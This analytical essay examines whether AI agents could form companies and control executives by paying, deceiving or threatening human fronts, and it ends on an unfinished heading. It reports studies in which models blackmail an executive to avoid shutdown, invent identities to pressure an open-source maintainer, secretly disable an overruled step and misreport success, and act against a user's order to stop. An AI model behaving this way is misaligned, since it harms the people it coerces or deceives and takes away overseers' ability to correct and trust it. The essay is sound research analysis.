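In spring 2026 the developer Justice Conder said that Manfred, an AI agent built by his project ClawBank, had formed its own company, Aineko LLC, in Ohio. A social media account in Manfred's name added, "I do not need permission to exist." Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* quotes Conder's claim that, to the company's knowledge, no agent had formed its own company before.

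*Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post by the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, lists the steps the agent took. It applied online for an employer identification number (EIN), which the US tax authority uses to identify a business, and received it within seconds. It opened an insured bank account in the LLC's name and set up a wallet for more than 30 digital assets. It planned to start trading cryptocurrency on its own by the end of May.

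The tax number is the easiest of these claims to check against the rules. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) requires every applicant except government bodies to name a "responsible party" who controls or directs the business and its funds. The responsible party must be an individual with a taxpayer number and cannot be a nominee. An AI agent has no taxpayer number, so the application either named a human as the person in control, most likely Conder, or was false. The speed of the reply proves little, because the online system issues numbers automatically, without anyone at the IRS considering whether software can run a company.

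The bank account raises the same problem. According to BlockEden.xyz, the agent supplied the customer identification required by the Bank Secrecy Act, a US law against money laundering. Some of those details presumably belonged to a human. An agent that enters a person's details on a form is doing what an assistant might do, and the person is still the one dealing with the bank.

The blog rentierdigital.xyz reports that Conder also signed as the company's legal guarantor, which would make him liable if it broke a contract or caused harm. No better source confirms this, but it fits the IRS requirement. In Bayern's method the founder leaves, whereas a guarantor has good reason to stay and monitor the business. If Conder is also the LLC's only member, he can rewrite its operating agreement to remove the agent. The same blog says that Ohio is working on a law to deny AI systems legal personhood.

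Manfred is therefore modest evidence that an AI agent can handle the paperwork of forming a company, but almost no evidence that the company is outside human control. Other firms already sell this paperwork as a service. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) advertises a product from Meow that lets an agent form an LLC and open its bank account in one conversation. According to the advertisement, the agent "walks you through" the process, so a customer still takes part in the conversation.

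The IRS form would also be a problem for a founder who really had left. It has no option for a company that nobody controls, so somebody would have to agree to be named as the person in charge, and the IRS record would be wrong from the first day.

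## How an AI system could pay, deceive or threaten people into acting for it

An AI agent that needs a name on a tax form or a signature on a contract could get it by paying, deceiving or threatening someone. Criminals have recruited fronts in all three ways. Each method would require the agent to have different resources, and the person who signed would know different things about who was behind the request.

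### Payment

To hire someone, an AI agent needs money it can spend and a way to check the work. Online labour platforms supply most of the other things it needs. Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that a user must first give the agent card details or a login, so the money normally comes from a human. The agent can then message workers, fill in forms and pay by itself.

RentAHuman, launched on 1 February 2026 by the software engineer Alex Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani, is a platform designed specifically for AI agents. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes how it works. A developer connects an agent to the site, where it can search a directory of people by location and hourly rate. The agent messages one of them or advertises a task, which the site calls a bounty. The site holds the payment until the worker uploads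 proof, typically a photograph with a time or place attached, and the agent accepts it.

Most of the jobs are small. Becher lists collecting packages, attending meetings, taking photographs and describing the taste of food. One listing that Krook quotes was for someone to meet "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. Another was for a survey of the quality of a high school in Haiti. In one of the site's best-known promotions, a worker stood in public holding a sign that said an AI had paid for it.

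An agent with money would have no trouble finding applicants on the site, which has far more registered workers than tasks. Nearly 600,000 people had registered by March, when Tani put the number of completed jobs at about 5,500. The site's own count had passed 776,000 by the time JURIST published *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). The homepage advertised 12,049 bounties on 20 February, but *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found only 303 live listings that day. The larger figure apparently counted every opening on every task the site had ever listed. The site had 539,000 registered workers at that point, or about 1,800 for each live listing, although one listing can hire several people.

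It is unclear how many of RentAHuman's clients are really agents. Reece Rogers, a Wired reporter who offered his services on the site, found human founders micromanaging supposedly autonomous agents to promote AI start-ups. heise online's *Rent a human* notes that people write some of the requests, and JURIST notes that an agent on the site usually works for a company or a developer. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 981 listings by hand, all but one from RentAHuman. Of the listings from accounts that the platform labels as agents or bots, 75.0% asked for physical action, proof of location or repeated monitoring, compared with 55.3% of those from accounts labelled human. YeckehZaare calls the comparison exploratory, and the sample was not random. The difference is consistent with agents hiring people for what software cannot do, but a person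 may have thought of the task even when the account is labelled as an agent.

Someone who takes a job on RentAHuman knows that the client may be software, but may find it much harder to tell what the job is for. Krook argues that an agent could divide a crime among workers who might not know they were involved in one, as in a heist film where only the mastermind knows the whole plan. The agent would not need loyal workers, because none of them would know enough to expose it. A worker's legal responsibility would depend largely on what he or she knew.

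Paying an executive to obey differs from paying a courier for a delivery, which ends once a photograph proves that the Pepsi arrived. If the freight broker's chief executive took money to sign whatever the planning system proposed, she would have to keep signing, and keep quiet about it, for as long as the arrangement lasted. A photograph couldn't prove that she had kept quiet, and neither side could ask a court to enforce the bargain. She also has more to lose than a courier, so the payments would have to continue and outweigh her salary, her reputation and the risk of prosecution.

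Nominee directors fall between the courier and the chief executive, since some of them already take money to follow instructions over a long period. An agent that wanted a signatory for an empty company could perhaps pay the going rate. Persuading the head of a working business to ignore her judgement would cost far more, and nothing in the published accounts of RentAHuman comes close to that.

### Deception

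Deceiving someone can cost an agent almost no money. It needs convincing text, an identity the victim can't easily check, and a channel through which the victim is used to receiving instructions. If the freight broker's chief executive were obeying emails that an agent had written in a major investor's name, she would sincerely tell any investigator who asked that the instructions came from the investor.

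In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that an agent had tried something similar on a real person. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber-security exercise in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. It counted 19 actions against real people or organisations, spread across ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

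In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a publicly used open-source project. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer has to approve it. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several people and used these identities to press one maintainer, who refused to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new name.

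The agent had no authority over the project, so it invented colleagues to try to get an approval from someone who did. This is the closest documented attempt by an AI agent to recruit an unwitting front, although the agent sought a single approval rather than lasting control. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. According to AISI, the deception was a by-product of the agent's persistence with a hard task.

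AISI cautions that faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although it also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI had also switched off filters that the public versions of these models have, so the rate of ten runs in 122 is a poor guide to ordinary use.

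One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. An invented investor could therefore outlast the agent that created her, and anyone trying to trace the front might find that several systems had written her emails over the years.

A false identity works better if whoever is behind it is persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or human persuader, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in agreement with those after a chat about something unrelated.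 Across the first two experiments, the AI systems raised agreement by about 14 points. Elite competitive debaters raised it by about 8, although they had chosen the topics, prepared for hours and could win £1,000.

In the last experiment, participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years. The AI system increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers.

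Most of the AI systems' advantage seems to have come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. An agent posing as a human investor would have to write like one, so it would lose this advantage. It would still argue about as well as a champion debater, which is probably enough to persuade most company boards.

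The AI systems' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. A front may have to keep cooperating for years, so one good conversation would not be enough, but an agent that writes to the chief executive every morning could keep repeating the argument. The stakes were also low in all of the experiments. Agreeing with a policy or giving away a few pence is much less risky than signing a contract that could bankrupt a firm.

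Software can influence a much more serious decision when the person already wants to make it. Krook recounts the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told his chatbot companion in December 2021 that he was an assassin and planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot called this "very wise" and told him he could do it. Police arrested him carrying a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. Chail knew he was talking to software. He was mentally ill and the plan was his own, so the case is evidence that a chatbot can strengthen an intention, but not that it can create one.

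An executive can also know that she is working with an AI system and still be wrong about what it has done. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested agents in simulated workplaces for serious misbehaviour. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a research project at an AI company and objected to an experiment on another model, but the project leader overruled it. In the clearest run, Gemini secretly disabled the disputed step, let the job finish and sent the team a summary that reported success. It admitted what it had done only when the leader asked whether the summary had left out any changes.

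If she had not asked, the team would have released the result on her authority, even though it was the opposite of what she had decided. Gemini interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, did so in one of 20, and ten other models did so in none of their 200 combined runs. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, and in 12 of its 20 runs Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. The rates therefore can't be used to rank the models or to estimate how often this happens in real offices.

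### Threats

To threaten someone, an agent needs leverage over them and a believable way to carry out the threat. Access to a company's email can provide both. Anthropic's study "Agentic Misalignment", published in June 2025, tested what models would do with that access.

The researchers let Claude read a fictional company's messages, which showed that an executive was having an affair and had scheduled Claude's shutdown for 5 p.m. The executive had the authority to cancel it. In the run that became famous, Claude tried to make him do so by writing that the board and others would receive proof of the affair unless he complied. VentureBeat quotes the demand: "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

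Anthropic stress-tested 16 models from several developers, according to NDTV's *This AI Model "Was Ready To Kill Someone"* (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be* and iAfrica reported the best-known results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
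| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (adapted test) | Meta | 12% |
| o3 (adapted test) | OpenAI | 9% |
| o4-mini (adapted test) | OpenAI | 1% |

iAfrica explains that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini misinterpreted the original prompt, so Anthropic left them out of the main results and gave them an adjusted version. The low figures at the bottom of the table are therefore not directly comparable with the high ones at the top.

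The study varied the pressure on the models. Its summary, quoted by NDTV, limits the claim about Claude to a scenario with both a threat to the system's continued operation and a clear conflict with its goals. The researchers also published their code so that others could change the assigned goals and the threat of replacement. eWeek reports that the model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of cases where it thought the scenario was real and 6.5% where it thought it was a test. That difference weakens the suspicion that the models were playing along with an obvious fiction. It also makes a low rate in any later test harder to trust, because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

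Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. Fortune (2025) observed that the test left the model only two real options, to accept its replacement or to attempt blackmail. (Fortune describes an engineer instead of an executive, as in an earlier test from the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic's report on its testing of that model.) OKdiario's *Esta IA intentó chantajear a un directivo* describes a similar design in the June study, where the researchers deliberately ruled out other options, such as getting somebody to reverse the shutdown. Willison called a different scenario in the study "particularly contrived". In that one, the executive is trapped in a dangerously hot server room and the model can cancel the call for help.

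Anthropic replied that it had deliberately removed the models' other options, and that the models preferred ethical alternatives when they had any. No researcher had told them to blackmail anyone. This is a fair answer if the aim was to find out whether a model could come up with blackmail and carry it out unprompted. But the objection still applies to using the 96% blackmail rate as a forecast. An agent in a real company could usually appeal to another manager, and nobody would have arranged for the compromising email to arrive in the same inbox as the shutdown notice.

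The rates in the table are also out of date, at least for Claude. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has ever resorted to blackmail in the test. Lynch and colleagues note that Claude's later system cards also report substantial progress. Anthropic traces the behaviour to the text the models first learn from, and heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* quotes the company blaming internet writing that portrays AI as "evil and self-preserving". Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, and it did too little to correct the behaviour in agents that could use tools.

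How far the perfect score can be trusted depends on how Anthropic fixed the problem. Training a model on examples of good behaviour in scenarios very like the test lowered its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Adding the model's reasoning about its values to the same examples brought the rate down to 3%. Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. These conversations are not much like the test, so there is more reason to think that what the model learned carries over to other situations.

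A model can pass the blackmail test and still misbehave in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Anthropic admits that its audits cannot yet rule out cases where Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. The perfect scores also cover only Anthropic's models, and Anthropic reported them itself.

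A person might also use an AI system to blackmail someone. In one of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into a vote. The target might never learn that an AI system was involved, and an investigator who did learn this would still have to find the user.

### Has it happened to a real executive?

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no confirmed case of an AI system bribing or coercing an executive on its own account. The closest reports involve people who aren't executives, or lack the details needed to check them.

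The best-documented case of an agent putting pressure on a real person involves Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the programming library matplotlib. After he rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun, the agent published a personal attack on him. Shambaugh's post on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes this as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the changes. The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February 2026 and called the project a social experiment. According to The Decoder, the operator claimed not to have commissioned the article or read it before publication. Because the operator is anonymous and has good reason to deny responsibility, it remains uncertain how far the agent acted on its own.

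According to a summary by Inc. Russia, Barmak Meftah, a partner at the investment firm Ballistic Ventures, told a TechCrunch podcast about an employee who tried to stop an AI agent from doing something. Meftah said the agent searched the employee's inbox, found compromising emails and threatened to send them to the board. This would be a real case of the behaviour seen in the 2025 experiment, but the summary names neither the employee nor the company. The story may be accurate, but for now it is an anecdote, and Meftah benefits if companies believe it. His firm invests in Witness AI, which sells protection against misbehaving agents and had just raised $58 million.

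People were clearly behind an extortion case in Israel, though an AI agent gave them capable advice on how to threaten the company. Arutz Sheva, an Israeli news outlet, reports that Russian hackers chose a large company as their victim, stole about half a million of its files, and then asked the agent how much the company could afford to pay. The agent settled on roughly $500,000 and helped write the ransom note. When the company offered to negotiate, the agent advised the hackers to present the payment as a kind of insurance.

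The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none exists. An executive who had taken a bribe or was being blackmailed would have reason to hide it. Meir Dan-Cohen, a legal theorist cited in JURIST, warned forty years ago that a company could lose all its humans without anyone noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same. Shambaugh's case became public because he wrote about it, and AISI found its own case only because a security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

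### Why such a hold may not last

A front who acts for money can be won over by a better offer. A rival might pay the freight broker's chief executive more to reveal who is paying her, and a prosecutor can offer leniency, which no agent can match. If the bank freezes the agent's account or the owner switches the agent off, the payments stop and she no longer has a reason to sign. She may still keep quiet for a while, since she can't expose the arrangement without admitting that she took the money.

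Someone the agent has deceived has no such secret to protect. If she phones the investor she believes has been emailing her instructions, the arrangement could end within minutes, and each unusual instruction gives her another reason to call. But in a company where nobody checks, deception may last longer than payment or threats, because she doesn't know she has anything to report. Once she learns the truth, she is likely to be a willing witness but a poor one, since she can hand over the emails but may have no idea who sent them.

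A victim of a threat knows at once that somebody is trying to control her. If the threat is to reveal a secret, she can make it worthless by disclosing the secret herself, and the agent loses its hold over her if it carries out the threat. Confessing early would probably also count in her favour if she had already signed something improper. Investigators whom LoPucki cites say that front men usually confess when confronted, which suggests that many are only waiting for someone to ask. But confessing gets harder the longer she waits, because every contract she signs under pressure gives the agent something new to threaten her with.

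A front who knows about the software also has to trust it. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, a founder who is closing his start-up uses GPT-5.5 to send investors a misleading notice that hides a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, the model sent the notice, came across stronger evidence of fraud, and leaked what it had found to the lawyer handling the closure. Although the founder had told it to stop acting, it later warned the investors from his laptop. Anyone who helps an agent conceal something runs a similar risk, and is less able to predict whether it will keep quiet than they would be with a human accomplice.

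An agent could try to make up for unreliable fronts by approaching many people. It can send messages with little effort, and RentAHuman has many applicants. But everyone who refuses knows about the approach and can report it, much as Shambaugh made the attack on him public. Approaching many people also works only when it doesn't matter who does the job, as with a small errand. The freight broker has only one chief executive, and an agent that approached her and failed might not get a second chance.

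An agent that already drafts her contracts has little reason to risk a bribe, a lie or a threat. If its proposals are usually good and she is usually busy, she may sign them all anyway.

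## How executives come to approve decisions they do not make

A chief executive who signs whatever a planning system proposes may be behaving sensibly. Checking takes time, and if the proposals are usually right, most checks will find nothing wrong. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole analyzed a similar situation with human subordinates in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguish formal authority from "real authority", or effective control over decisions, and argue that real authority depends on who has the information.

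### A model of rubber-stamping

The model has a principal, who holds the formal authority, and a subordinate, who looks for projects on her behalf. At first, neither can tell the projects apart. By making an effort, the principal has a probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has a probability e. The subordinate then recommends a project. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever he recommended. If she isn't, she accepts his recommendation, because a blind choice could be disastrous and his favourite is usually worth something to her too. The subordinate therefore decides, in effect, whenever he is informed and she is not, which has a probability of (1 − E)e.

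Suppose the freight broker's chief executive has two hours each morning to check proposals. Each check takes 12 minutes, so she can do ten. When the planning system was new, it sent 11 proposals a day, and she was informed about roughly nine in ten of them. Now it sends 50, so she can be informed about only one in five. The system is informed 95% of the time in both periods.

| Proposals a day | E | Chief executive decides | Planning system decides | Neither is informed |
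|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.04 |

The planning system's share has risen from under a tenth to about three quarters, though the executive works as hard as before and still has every power the board gave her. Aghion and Tirole call this overload. Urgency has a similar effect in their model. A principal who can investigate only after a proposal arrives will investigate more briefly if the opportunity is short-lived, and won't investigate at all if she trusts the subordinate enough.

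The model also explains why better software gets less scrutiny. Let B be the profit from the principal's favourite project, and α the fraction of B that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. If she is informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, her expected profit before the cost of her effort is EB + (1 − E)eαB. Extra checking therefore adds (1 − αe)B per unit of E. With α at 0.95, that gain is 0.525B if the system is informed half the time, but only about 0.1B if it is informed 95% of the time. In the second case, a chief executive who lets E fall from 0.9 to 0.2 reduces her expected profit from 99% of B to 92%. To avoid that loss she would have to check 45 proposals a day, which would take nine hours.

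This reasoning depends on her knowing α. If one of the freight broker's investors secretly rewrote the system's instructions to favour his own haulier, α might drop to 0.6 and her expected profit to about 66% of B. She would keep checking as little as before, because she chose that amount when the software deserved more trust.

Some of the model's other assumptions fit software less well than people. In the model, each side is either fully informed or not informed at all, whereas an executive may half understand a forecast. The model also assumes that a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it, because a bad project would hurt him as well. A planning system might instead produce a confident proposal from poor data, so the 4% of cases in which neither side is informed would end in contracts instead of inaction. Finally, e rises as E falls in the model, because people show more initiative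 when the boss interferes less. Software does not need that encouragement, so holding e at 0.95 is a reasonable simplification for the planning system but would not be for a human buyer.

The formula also counts every decision equally. Aghion and Tirole predict that a principal will check more where she has more at stake. An executive who approves 49 small bookings without checking them, but carefully checks the contract that could bankrupt the firm, may therefore have kept the control that matters. A low average E is worrying mainly when E is also low for the big decisions.

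### Does competition force executives to stop checking?

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that competition would prevent the chief executive from checking everything, even if she wanted to. His post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a fictional "production web". Technology companies sell software that recommends profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The mostly automated ones trade with each other faster than human-run banks and regulators can follow, and their overwhelmed boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Eventually, the companies use up resources that humans need to survive.

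Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep up by automating themselves. Each version ends the same way, because the competitive pressure does not depend on who automates first. He concludes that restraining a particular company or AI system may not be enough.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people's labour and thought. As AI systems replace both, that reason weakens, and voting and consumer choice lose force too. No AI system has to seize power for this to happen. In business, they expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage against those that cede control, and perhaps to become uncompetitive. They also expect companies to stop training people for work that software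 will probably take over, even before it does. This may be the more serious prediction for the freight broker, because a firm that stops training freight buyers this year will have fewer people able to check a proposal in five years, even if it later wants them.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he notes that the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' account only makes matters worse, so society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, which could slow or reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. That gives reason to expect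 resistance to be difficult, but it doesn't justify leaving resistance out of the account.

Another critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, questions whether handing over decisions is bad at all. It argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, and that an AI system that shared their aims might give them more effective control of their situation. It also asks why people could not deal with problems as they emerged. These objections have some force against the production web, since software that served a company's shareholders would have no obvious reason to stop serving them. Critch's story avoids this by giving the companies opaque objectives, left over from training on whatever business practices were productive at the time. Even with perfectly loyal software, a board could bring about part of the same result by telling the software to stop asking for approval because asking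 is slow.

The competitive argument is much stronger as an explanation of why executives check less than as a forecast of human extinction. Even that explanation depends on the market. A freight broker that takes an hour to approve a booking may lose the lorry to a faster rival, but it probably loses very little by taking a day to approve a twelve-month contract. A rival that never reads its contracts could go bankrupt because of one.

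### How often people overrule the software

The oldest field evidence comes from public offices and predates language models. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending, and according to published figures they override it about 3% of the time.

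Low override rates like these could mean that the software was usually right, though they are often taken as proof of rubber-stamping. In the simplest version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal is informed with probability E, and she and her subordinate prefer the same project with probability α. She overrules him whenever she is informed and they differ, so she rejects a share E(1 − α) of his proposals. A careful official (E = 0.9) who would disagree with 4% of the software's advice therefore has an override rate of 3.6%, the same as a careless one (E = 0.2) who would disagree with 18% of it if he looked. Aghion and Tirole add that subordinates may hold back proposals they expect the principal to reject, which lowers the rate further. Other measures are therefore needed, besides the override rate, to distinguish agreement from deference.

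Language models give their users more to read, which may make them more likely to agree. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of the models' answers, and that longer explanations raised people's confidence without making the answers more accurate. The experiment measured trust in answers to test questions, so it is weak evidence of what a manager would do with the company's money.

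Software development offers better evidence from real workplaces, because programmers leave a record of who approved what. A programmer normally submits a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief called for engineers to double their output with AI tools. They had just about done so ten months later, when the company labelled around 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

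The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Within months, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. This is close to what the model predicts for an overloaded principal. Yet the share of changes the company later had to undo stayed flat, as did the number of later fixes. The reviewers may have been right to relax, the automated checks may have caught what they missed, or some faults may take longer to appear than the study lasted. The study covers only one company, which the researchers call an unusually favourable place to introduce AI.

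Evidence from public software projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of those with no sign of AI authorship, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active accounts produced it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before programmers had agentic tools.

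People who review AI-written code seem to put more effort into it than into human code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. The same paper cites work by Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-generated pull requests get no review at all. The two findings are compatible if people focus on a few changes and let the rest through.

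### Managers who wanted the system switched off

Some Amazon warehouse managers have resisted automated recommendations instead of deferring to them. Amazon is testing Full Facility Load Balancing, a system that recommends moving workers between parts of a warehouse and updates its calculations about every three minutes. Dagens PS's *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket* reports that Amazon's internal analyses put the possible savings at $193 million and nearly seven million working hours a year. Business Insider obtained documents and messages showing that managers ignored the recommendations, worked around them and asked engineers to disable the automation.

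newmoney's *Amazon*, a Greek summary of that reporting, describes one manager who asked for the system to be switched off immediately and promised to explain later. Within minutes a product manager agreed to suspend enforcement. Managers complained that the software pulled people away from critical areas after brief dips in volume. In HuffPost's *'Apágalo ahora y te lo explico'*, one of them asks whether it understands that a very large man is better at chasing packages than a small woman of 67.

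These managers could see the warehouse floor, so they knew things the software did not take into account. That may be why they resisted when the Polish clerks did not, although a clerk who overruled the computer might also have had to justify doing so. But the managers' resistance was not always in Amazon's interest. According to company documents described in a Chinese summary published by ifeng, some sites kept too many staff or hid hours by editing time records.

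Amazon responded by planning to take away some of the managers' discretion. One document argued that recommendations had to be backed by mandatory rules, because manual changes and old habits would undermine even the best algorithms. Another argued that nobody could measure an algorithm's accuracy unless managers followed it. That is fair, since once a manager moves the workers back, nobody can see what would have happened. But it also means that a high override rate can become a reason to forbid overrides. A plan set full enforcement as the goal for 2026.

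Amazon disputes this account. It says it is testing the system at a small number of US sites, managers still make the final staffing decisions, and the complaints came from a few managers early in the trial. If the company does enforce the recommendations, the managers will have lost control through an ordinary decision by their employer that everyone involved knows about.

### Can the executive take the decision back?

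A chief executive who lets her accountant prepare the tax return keeps control because she can read it, ask for changes or hire another accountant. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses routes to human extinction and disempowerment, makes a similar point about whole societies. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives and the rules, and they lose control permanently only when they have no realistic way to restore it. They could still have formal authority after losing control.

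On this view, the freight broker's chief executive is still in charge if she could realistically overrule the planning system and run the business afterwards. Her rights would face a similar test under IFRS 10. To overrule the system, she must first know that something is wrong and know enough about freight to describe a better contract. A year of signing without reading erodes her knowledge of freight, and she may never learn of a problem if the system also writes the reports she relies on.

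She also needs time before the decision takes effect. She can cancel a proposal that waits until Friday, but if a haulier's offer expires at nine, she must sign it or lose the lorry. She needs people, too. If the firm has dismissed its buyers, hiring others could take months, and they would have to learn which hauliers turn up. Finally, the work has to continue in some other way while she makes the change, because the manufacturers will still want their goods collected tomorrow. But the price history may be in the software vendor's database, and the hauliers may have dealt only with the planning system for two years.

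These obstacles usually make a decision expensive to reverse rather than impossible. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who can stop a project after it has started, but only at a cost, so she stops it only when it is bad enough to justify that cost. If a month without the planning system would cost the freight broker £200,000, the chief executive has reason to tolerate any smaller loss that the system causes. Her power to overrule the system would still protect the firm from a disaster, but not from a steady run of slightly bad contracts, which is what an investor with a secret stake in a haulier would want.

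*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes a related argument about AI systems that can only give advice. A person is free to ignore any single piece of advice, but over a long relationship, both the share of advice she follows and what she wants can drift without her feeling either change as a loss. The paper measures a person's power by what she can still guarantee regardless of what the adviser says. Two years ago, the freight broker's chief executive could have guaranteed that the lorries would go out at roughly the market price. If her buyers have left, she can now guarantee only that she won't sign. The argument is mathematical and doesn't show how quickly real executives drift, but its measure is useful because it doesn't depend on how often an executive has said no.

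A single company, at least, can also recover its staff and skills. A board that saw the danger could keep two buyers on the payroll and let them arrange a tenth of the freight. The company would be paying for a backup it might never use, and a competitor without that expense could undercut it. But boards already accept that kind of expense when they buy insurance.

### The moral crumple zone

The executive may lose control of the decisions and still get the blame for them. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator takes the moral and legal blame when something fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

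One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion considered only those. Elish points out that automation had also left pilots with less practice at flying by hand, so formal authority over the aircraft returned to them when they were least able to use it.

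The freight broker's chief executive could find herself in a similar position if the twelve-month contract ruined the firm, because her name is on it and the log records her approval. How much blame she deserves depends on why she stopped checking. She is much like the pilots if the board raised the number of proposals from 11 to 50 and dismissed the buyers over her objections, but she took the risk herself if she had enough time and staff and chose not to read the proposals. An inquiry that considers only her signature will miss the role of whoever set her workload.

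Some companies plan to divide the work this way from the start. Skyfall AI, the start-up that wants to buy a business and install an AI chief executive, expects the software to take over pricing, marketing, finance and operations. But its technical chief, Kaheer Suleman, told reporters that people should always remain responsible to some extent, according to Dagens PS's *Köper hela företaget*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that he could imagine staying on as the public face of a company run largely by software. Two organisation scholars, writing in Stuff, call this a reversal of the Mechanical Turk, the eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. Altman described the role publicly, but an executive who has drifted into it may sincerely believe that she still makes the decisions.

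## Testing whether the executive or the system decides

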